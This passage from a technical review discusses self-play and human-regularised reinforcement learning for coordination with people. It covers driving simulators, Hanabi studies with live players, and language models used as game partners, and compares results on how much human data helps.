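Most self-play drivers receive an exact list of nearby objects, which real cars don't have. *Pictura* (2026) makes the point that few if any on-board sensors could supply this information. Learning from images by trial and error is very slow, so Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, split the problem into three stages:

1. **Train a teacher.** A small network learns by self-play from the exact list of objects, much as in Gigaflow.
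2. **Train a student.** A larger network sees a simplified image in which cars are plain boxes. Copies of it control all the cars, and the teacher works out what each should do next.
3. **Adapt to real cameras.** The researchers pair real photographs with simplified images of the same scenes. They retrain only the part of the student that processes images.

In the second stage, the student minimises the average of

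L(π_student(oᵢ), τᵢ)

over every car i, where oᵢ is the image that car sees, τᵢ is the path the teacher would take from there, and L measures the difference between the two plans. The student learns from situations that its own mistakes lead to, which recordings of good drivers rarely contain.

Rowe and colleagues tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator built from photographs of real streets. They compared it with networks of the same design that had learned by copying human driving:

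| Network | Copied people | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plans a single path | 20.7 | 33.2 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play did better with both designs. Adding simulated examples of recovery from mistakes raised the second human-trained network to 38.1, almost level with self-play. On another benchmark, NAVSIM-v2, the human-trained network with these examples scored higher than self-play, 54.7 to 50.1.

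In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, where other cars behave aggressively, the self-play agent scored 21.6 and the human-trained agent scored 32.5. The self-play agent gave way and often got stuck, while the human-trained agent tended to drive fast enough to escape. However, the human-trained agent collided at an average of 5.3 metres per second, compared with 2.0 for the self-play agent, so its higher score in those scenes doesn't mean it is the safer driver.

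It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from practising with copies. When the single-path student was the only learning car and the others followed recordings, it scored 30.1 instead of 33.2, a modest loss. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a teacher that learned alone among recorded and rule-based cars with one that also had up to ten copies of itself in the scene, and neither had a consistent advantage.

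### Human knowledge in the simulator

None of these agents learned by copying recorded human driving, but all of them relied on knowledge that people had supplied in other ways:

| Agent | Map | Use of recorded traffic in training | Examples of rules in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Synthetic towns | None | Follow the lane, stop at red lights |
| Tartu | Real city | None | Follow the lane, stop at red lights |
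| SHRED | Real cities | Set vehicle sizes and comfort limits | Pedestrians should use crossings, cyclists should keep to the edge |
| Rowe and colleagues | Real cities | Set up scenes and controlled pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights | Avoid collisions, stay on the road |

Rowe and colleagues also used real camera images for the final stage. SHRED's designers set its comfort limits from 80,000 recorded scenes and doubled a car's penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Some of this work is therefore more accurately described as training without human driving to copy than as training without human data.

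Road maps show some of the most important driving conventions. A self-play agent in the corridor game can't predict which side a stranger will choose, but every lane on a road map has a direction. Gigaflow's agent also trains on mirrored maps, and the nuPlan benchmark includes places where people drive on the left. One policy can handle both left-hand and right-hand traffic because it observes each lane's direction. Mirroring the maps resembles other-play's relabelling, except that all drivers get the same version.

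Supplying conventions this way lets a designer move an agent to a new city by changing the map, without recording thousands of drivers. The self-play driver in *TerraTransfer* (2026) used only the road geometry from real maps, and a program picked its destinations from the road network. But a designer can include only the conventions that somebody has identified and written down. A map can show who has priority at a junction, but not how small a gap local drivers accept. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that richer right-of-way conventions may not emerge unless the simulator or reward includes them.

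### From simulation to public roads

The results for Gigaflow, the Tartu agents, SHRED and Rowe and colleagues' agents all come from simulators or recorded scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait until researchers transfer such policies to real vehicles. The Tartu researchers still consider their agents' collision rates too high for real streets, and they assume the agents detect everything nearby perfectly.

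PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as part of how the company trains autonomous trucks for rare and dangerous situations. This shows commercial interest in the approach, but it is not evidence of how well the trucks coordinate with people.

None of the benchmarks described here includes a live human driver. Before anyone risks a road test, people could drive the other cars in a simulator, just as they played the second cook in Overcooked. Such a study could repeat the Tartu stop-line test with a person on the main road and an agent on the side road, then count how often the person has to brake because the agent didn't wait.

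## Deciding whether to add human data

The self-play drivers in the previous section learned only the conventions their designers put into the map or the reward. Recordings of people also contain conventions that nobody has written down. Human-regularised self-play, the method behind the Hanabi proxies and the best Diplomacy agents, lets designers combine these recordings with self-play. The proxies learned from far more games than most designers could collect, so it matters whether a small number of recordings would also help.

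### How the penalty works

As with the proxies, the designer first trains a clone to imitate the people in the recordings, then freezes it and uses it only as a reference. The agent trains by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the clone.

Cornelisse and colleagues, who applied the method to driving, train the agent to minimise

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ × E[KL(π_clone(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o))]

| Symbol | Meaning |
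|---|---|
| θ | the adjustable numbers in the agent's network |
| L_RL | the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the agent earns more reward |
| o | what the agent observes |
| π_θ | the agent's policy |
| π_clone | the frozen clone's policy |
| KL | the sum over all actions a of π_clone(a \| o) × ln(π_clone(a \| o)/π_θ(a \| o)) |
| E | the average over situations the agent reaches in its own games |
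| λ | the weight of the penalty |

The corridor game shows the effect of the weight λ. Suppose nine in ten people keep right, and the clone has learned this proportion exactly. The table gives the score each of three policies gets when playing with a copy of itself, followed by that score minus λ × KL for three values of λ.

| Policy | KL | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 2 | Score with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
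| Keep right 99% of the time | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Keep left 99% of the time | 3.82 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −6.66 | 0.11 |
| Keep right 90% of the time, as people do | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With no penalty, left and right are equally good, and the agent learns one or the other by chance. A small penalty weight is enough to make the agent choose right, while still letting it keep right more consistently than people do. With a large weight, the best policy also copies people's inconsistency, which lowers the score with people from 0.89 to 0.82. As the weight grows without limit, the agent's policy approaches the clone's, including its mistakes.

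Dizdarević and colleagues found the same pattern in two-player Hanabi. They trained eight agents that started from one clone and differed only in the weight. In their version of the loss, a weight of 1 would ignore the score altogether. These are five of the agents:

| Weight λ | Human moves predicted correctly | Perfect games in 5,000 | Games scoring 0 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7% | 143 | 0 |
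| 0.01 | 43.3% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57.1% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63.4% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 66.8% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human moves. The agents with weights of 0 and 0.01 scored well with their own copies but badly with the clone, although they had started as copies of it. The agent with a weight of 0.70 kept some of the clone's tendency to lose all its lives. Weights between about 0.1 and 0.3 preserved most of the human conventions and eliminated almost all the lost games. A designer has to repeat this search for each task, because the best weight depends on the size of the rewards and on how good the clone is.

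### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data the method needs. Their simulator recreates nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded traffic. Each road user starts at its recorded starting point and has to reach its recorded endpoint. The reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding or leaving the road, without Gigaflow's extra terms for comfort or lane-keeping.

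The clones trained on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving, using only the path of the car that made each recording, which an expert drove by hand. Each agent then trained by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with λ set to 0.075. This took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

In each of the main test's 10,000 unseen scenes, the agent drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front of it and the agent was moving towards that vehicle. For comparison, the researchers tested SMART, a model that learns to imitate recorded traffic.

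| Training | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human driving | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play + 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play + 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play + 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play + 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation, 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
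| Imitation, 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of the imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. The 52 days count one car per scene, but the imitation model learned from all the cars, so it had several times more driving to copy. The remaining collisions were also milder. With human data, 2.0% of collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% without it.

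Overall success improved only slightly, because the agent with 30 minutes of data left the road more than twice as often as the agent with none. Ten minutes of data reduced at-fault collisions but increased total collisions from 2.7% to 3.9%. Too little data can therefore be worse than none, probably because a clone trained on so little is a poor guide.

Much of the improvement seems to come from driving more slowly. Agents trained with human data took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for those trained without it. Cornelisse and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, which encourages an agent to arrive as soon as possible. With human data, the distance the agent ran ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres, while its sideways error fell from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In their videos, the agents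 with human data also kept larger gaps and gave way at junctions.

A designer could slow the agent down without recordings by adding rewards for comfort and sensible speeds, as Gigaflow's designers did. The study didn't include such an agent, so it shows that recordings improve a very simple reward, but not that they work better than a carefully designed one. Recordings may still take less work, since collecting half an hour of driving is easier than balancing nine reward terms.

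### Whether the advantage survives a harder test

No live person took part in the study, and replayed drivers can't react, so they never give way and will drive into the back of an agent that stops unexpectedly. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some agents in replayed traffic. In that traffic, those agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than any agent in the table. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2%. An agent can therefore do very well on the replay test by learning to avoid cars that never respond.

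The researchers also tested how the number of training scenes affected performance in the 200 scenes where the agent's recorded path crossed other paths most often. They ran the test with replayed traffic and with traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula from the previous section. The table shows at-fault collisions.

| Training scenes | Replayed, no human driving | Replayed, 30 minutes | Formula, no human driving | Formula, 30 minutes |
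|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Training on a wider variety of scenes reduced collisions far more than adding human driving data. Going from 10 scenes to 10,000, without human data, cut the rate of at-fault collisions in replayed traffic from 46.2% to 4.1%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving then lowered it to 2.4%. For a designer with few maps, collecting more of them is a better first step than adding human data.

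The benefit of human data was also less consistent when the other cars could react. With 10,000 scenes and formula-driven traffic, the agent with 30 minutes of data did no better than the agent with none. With 50,000 scenes, the agent with 30 minutes did better by one percentage point, but the agent with three hours did almost the same as the agent with none, at 3.6%. The imitation model caused collisions in 2.7% of the difficult replayed scenes, about the same as self-play with 30 minutes of data, but it arrived without incident far less often.

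Two details make the headline figures less certain. An appendix gives the at-fault rate without human data as 0.5% to 1% with 50,000 scenes, which conflicts with the 2.1% in the main results unless it refers to different traffic. The "30 minutes" figure also covers only the driving that the agent learned to copy. The starting positions and destinations came from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of traffic. These are easier to collect than good driving data, but they still give the simulator information about where people go.

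### Using a larger model as the reference

*SPACeR* replaces the small clone with a large model that has already learned to imitate traffic. This reference model sees the whole scene, while each agent in training sees only what is within 50 metres. The agent receives an extra reward of

α × ln π_ref(a | s)

for each action a in scene s, where π_ref is the reference model's policy and α is a weight. Training also subtracts β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), with β as the weight. The two policies are in the opposite order from the loss of Cornelisse and colleagues, so this penalty is largest when the agent does something that people almost never do. It is more lenient if the agent ignores one of several things that people often do.

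The method scored 0.741 for realism in Waymo's simulated-traffic challenge, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play, 0.716 for regularising towards a small clone, and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The finished agent had about 65,000 parameters, one fiftieth as many as that imitation model, and it simulated traffic nearly ten times as fast.

Most of the benefit came from the KL penalty. Realism was 0.70 with the task reward alone. Adding only the penalty raised it to 0.73, while adding only the reward for likely actions lowered it slightly, to 0.69, probably because rewarding the single most probable action discourages variety, and people in the same situation do different things. With the penalty in place, the researchers could remove the reward for reaching the destination without losing realism.

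The reference model did not need to be very good. One that scored only 0.64 for realism still produced an agent that scored 0.73. Cornelisse and colleagues also found that agents far outperformed their clones. The clone trained on 30 minutes of driving arrived without incident in 37% of replayed scenes, while the agent that used it as a reference did so in 96.8%. In driving, the clone needs to show roughly how people behave, and the agent can learn to drive well through self-play.

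The two studies' results differ on whether a small clone is enough. In *SPACeR*, a small clone added 0.006 to the realism score, while Cornelisse and colleagues report a rise from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data. Cornelisse's agents trained for 20 times as many steps and used a different simulator, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The realism score is also imperfect because it rewards similarity to what the recorded driver did. In one scene in *SPACeR*, the driver turned into a car park, and the agent lost points for legally driving straight on.

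### A test with live Hanabi players

The best evidence from live people comes from *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They had about 235,000 two-player games for training, from a general board-game website. The average score was 15.88, so these players were much more ordinary than the enthusiasts whose games produced the Hanabi proxies.

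Their method trains a best response to a model of people, and uses the clone to keep both human-like:

1. **Model several skill levels.** A clone alone is often weaker than the people it copies. The program therefore looks ahead to estimate each move's future score, Q(a), and picks moves with probability proportional to π_clone(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ). A large λ gives ordinary human play, and a small one gives stronger play. The researchers trained a new model on 250,000 games played at four settings of λ.
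2. **Train the partner.** The agent practises with this model and picks the move with the highest Q(a) + λ × ln π_clone(a), with λ set to 0.1.
3. **Look ahead during play.** The finished agent checks its moves by simulation, mainly to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar positions.

The second step discourages odd moves that are only slightly better. Suppose a normal move is worth 20.0 points and people choose it half the time, while an odd move is worth 20.1 but people choose it once in a thousand times. The normal move rates 20.0 − 0.07 = 19.93 and the odd one 20.1 − 0.69 = 19.41, so the agent plays the normal move. The odd move's small advantage may come only from a quirk in the model of people that real people don't share.

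Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers. Each played one game with the regularised agent, one with an ordinary best response to the clone and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The testers did not know which partner was which, and the agents paused before moving to disguise their speed. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the regularised agent |
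|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

Across this mixed group, people scored higher with either agent than with an expert. The experts were much better partners for other experts, who know the same conventions, but did badly with beginners. Their long experience in one community did not make them good partners for strangers in general, and a model of ordinary players seems to have been more useful than skill.

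The standard errors for the three overall averages are between 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the lead over the experts suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The regularised agent's lead over the ordinary best response is weaker still, because almost all of it comes from the two newcomers. Without them, both agents average about 17.4. In this test, the benefit came from practising with a model of people rather than from the penalty.

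In a second experiment, where the penalty and the look-ahead had a better chance to help, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. Their average score was 22.23 with the regularised agent and 21.21 with the ordinary one, and they had perfect games 31.9% and 22.5% of the time, respectively. Neither difference quite reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The study also didn't test the penalty, the stronger human model and the look-ahead separately, so the results don't show which of them produced the difference.

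Hu and colleagues left out agents trained without human data because such agents had scored about 16 points with a similar clone, while the agents in the study scored about 23. But the agents in the study had practised with models of the same players the clone imitated, so the clone was an easier partner for them. The study shows how well a designer can do with a large archive of human data, but it doesn't measure how much the archive would improve on the best method that uses none.

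### Why a little data helped more in driving

In the Hanabi challenge, off-belief learning beat every method that used a small human dataset, which seems to contradict the driving result. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since Dizdarević and colleagues trained their two-player agents on 1,000 games, or about 65,000 moves, while 30 minutes of driving contains only 18,000 steps.

The two studies' results differ partly because they made different comparisons. Cornelisse and colleagues compared their driving method with plain self-play. In Hanabi, a small dataset also improved on plain self-play and fell short only against off-belief learning, which uses no human data. The driving study didn't include a comparable method, such as training an agent with randomised drivers. A small amount of human data can therefore be better than plain self-play and still worse than a good method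 that uses none.

The tasks also differ in how much a small prediction error matters. The clone trained on 30 minutes of driving predicted the exact action only 36% of the time, but it was within five small steps of the right value 87% of the time, and braking slightly too gently is usually harmless. Hanabi has no near misses like this, and each error can send a completely different message. The clone trained on 1,000 games predicted 46% of human moves, compared with 67% for one trained on the full collection.

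Some human habits also appear in recordings more often than others. Every second of driving shows how fast people go and how much room they leave. A Hanabi convention such as the finesse may appear only occasionally, and a small clone can miss it. Driving has rare conventions too, such as who goes first at an unusual junction, and 30 minutes of driving may contain no examples of them. A low average collision rate would not reveal that these examples were missing.

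An agent that practised with a clone trained on the full collection of Hanabi games outperformed off-belief learning. But Dizdarević and colleagues built the test proxies from the same games, which favours that agent. Its advantage might be smaller, or disappear, in a test with live players from another community.

### Language models as partners

Language models can supply human conventions without recordings of people doing the task, because people have described many conventions in writing. But a language model has learned from human data even if the designer collects no human games, so its success as a partner is not evidence that training without human data works.

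*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in Hanabi, in teams of two to five. In most games, all the players were copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. These averages count the cards played before a team lost its last life, so they are more generous than scores in the Hanabi challenge. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do.

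Some of the lost points had little to do with conventions. When the models had to keep their own notes on what each player knew, instead of getting this from the game program, OpenAI's o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower.

Ramesh and colleagues also put one copy of a stronger model, Grok 3 Mini, into teams of a weaker one, o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the two models' own averages, whereas self-play agents from separate runs often fail completely when they play together. A shared background of human text may explain this difference, but they tested only one pair of models. Shared text also doesn't settle every convention, since different models interpreted the same light signal in opposite ways in the cat-and-dog game described earlier.

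For a fast game, a language model can write the policy in advance. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind cross-environment co-play) does this for Overcooked. The language model writes a program of if-then rules. Some rules predict what the partner will do next, and others use that prediction to choose an action. After the program plays some games, the language model reads a summary of what went wrong and rewrites the rules that caused trouble. The finished program doesn't call the model, so it reacts 97% faster than agents that consult one during play.

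With artificial partners, the program scored 35.4% more than the average of eight other methods, which included self-play, fictitious co-play and cloning. Some of those methods were weak. The program came first in eight of ten tests, beating the next best method by between 4% and 9%. The researchers also tested it with live people, but compared it only with simpler versions of itself. Predicting the partner's behaviour raised the average score in all five kitchens. The study doesn't show whether people do better with this program than with an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

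*DuoCook* (2026) tests current vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, in 20 kitchens with realistic graphics. Five models completed between 7.5% and 35% of the orders. A single model controlled both cooks, and the game paused while it computed its next move, so these scores measure planning from images rather than cooperation with a separate partner.

All three studies use games with fixed rules and a score. They provide no evidence about open-ended joint work, such as planning a project with a person, where the partners may also have to agree on what counts as success. Ramesh and colleagues suggest studying less structured settings in future work.

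A language model can also replace the clone. Ramesh and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Hu and Sadigh in which a person writes instructions for how the agent should play. A language model turns these into preferences over actions, which guide a smaller agent during reinforcement learning. This method could suit a task with written conventions but few recordings.

### Criteria for choosing

The right amount of human data depends mainly on where the important conventions can be found.

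| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| The rules, map or reward contain the conventions that matter, or partners can see each other and adjust | No recordings: self-play in varied tasks with varied partners |
| Many policies earn the same reward, human habits show in almost every moment, and small prediction errors do little harm | Minutes to hours of recordings, with a penalty for departing from a clone |
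| People rely on rare signals whose meaning depends on context, and a large archive exists | Training with a model of people built from the whole archive |
| People have written the conventions down, but few recordings exist | A language model that writes the policy or guides its training |

Overcooked mostly belongs in the first row. Kang and colleagues, for example, got strong results with live players by varying only the artificial partners. Ordinary driving fits the second row, and expert Hanabi fits the third. Off-belief learning is still a strong choice for Hanabi if the designer has no archive.

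The recordings should come from the people who will use the system. The agents that learned from a general board-game website worked well with beginners and intermediate players but less well with experts, who mostly play elsewhere. A thousand games from the intended users may be more useful than a hundred thousand from other players, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Before paying for more data, a designer can also measure its benefit by training one agent without recordings and others with increasing amounts, as Cornelisse and colleagues did, and stop collecting when the results level off. The agent without recordings should use the best available method, because plain self-play is easy to beat. The designer should also check each type of failure separately. In the driving study, a collision figure alone would not have shown the increase in cars leaving the road.
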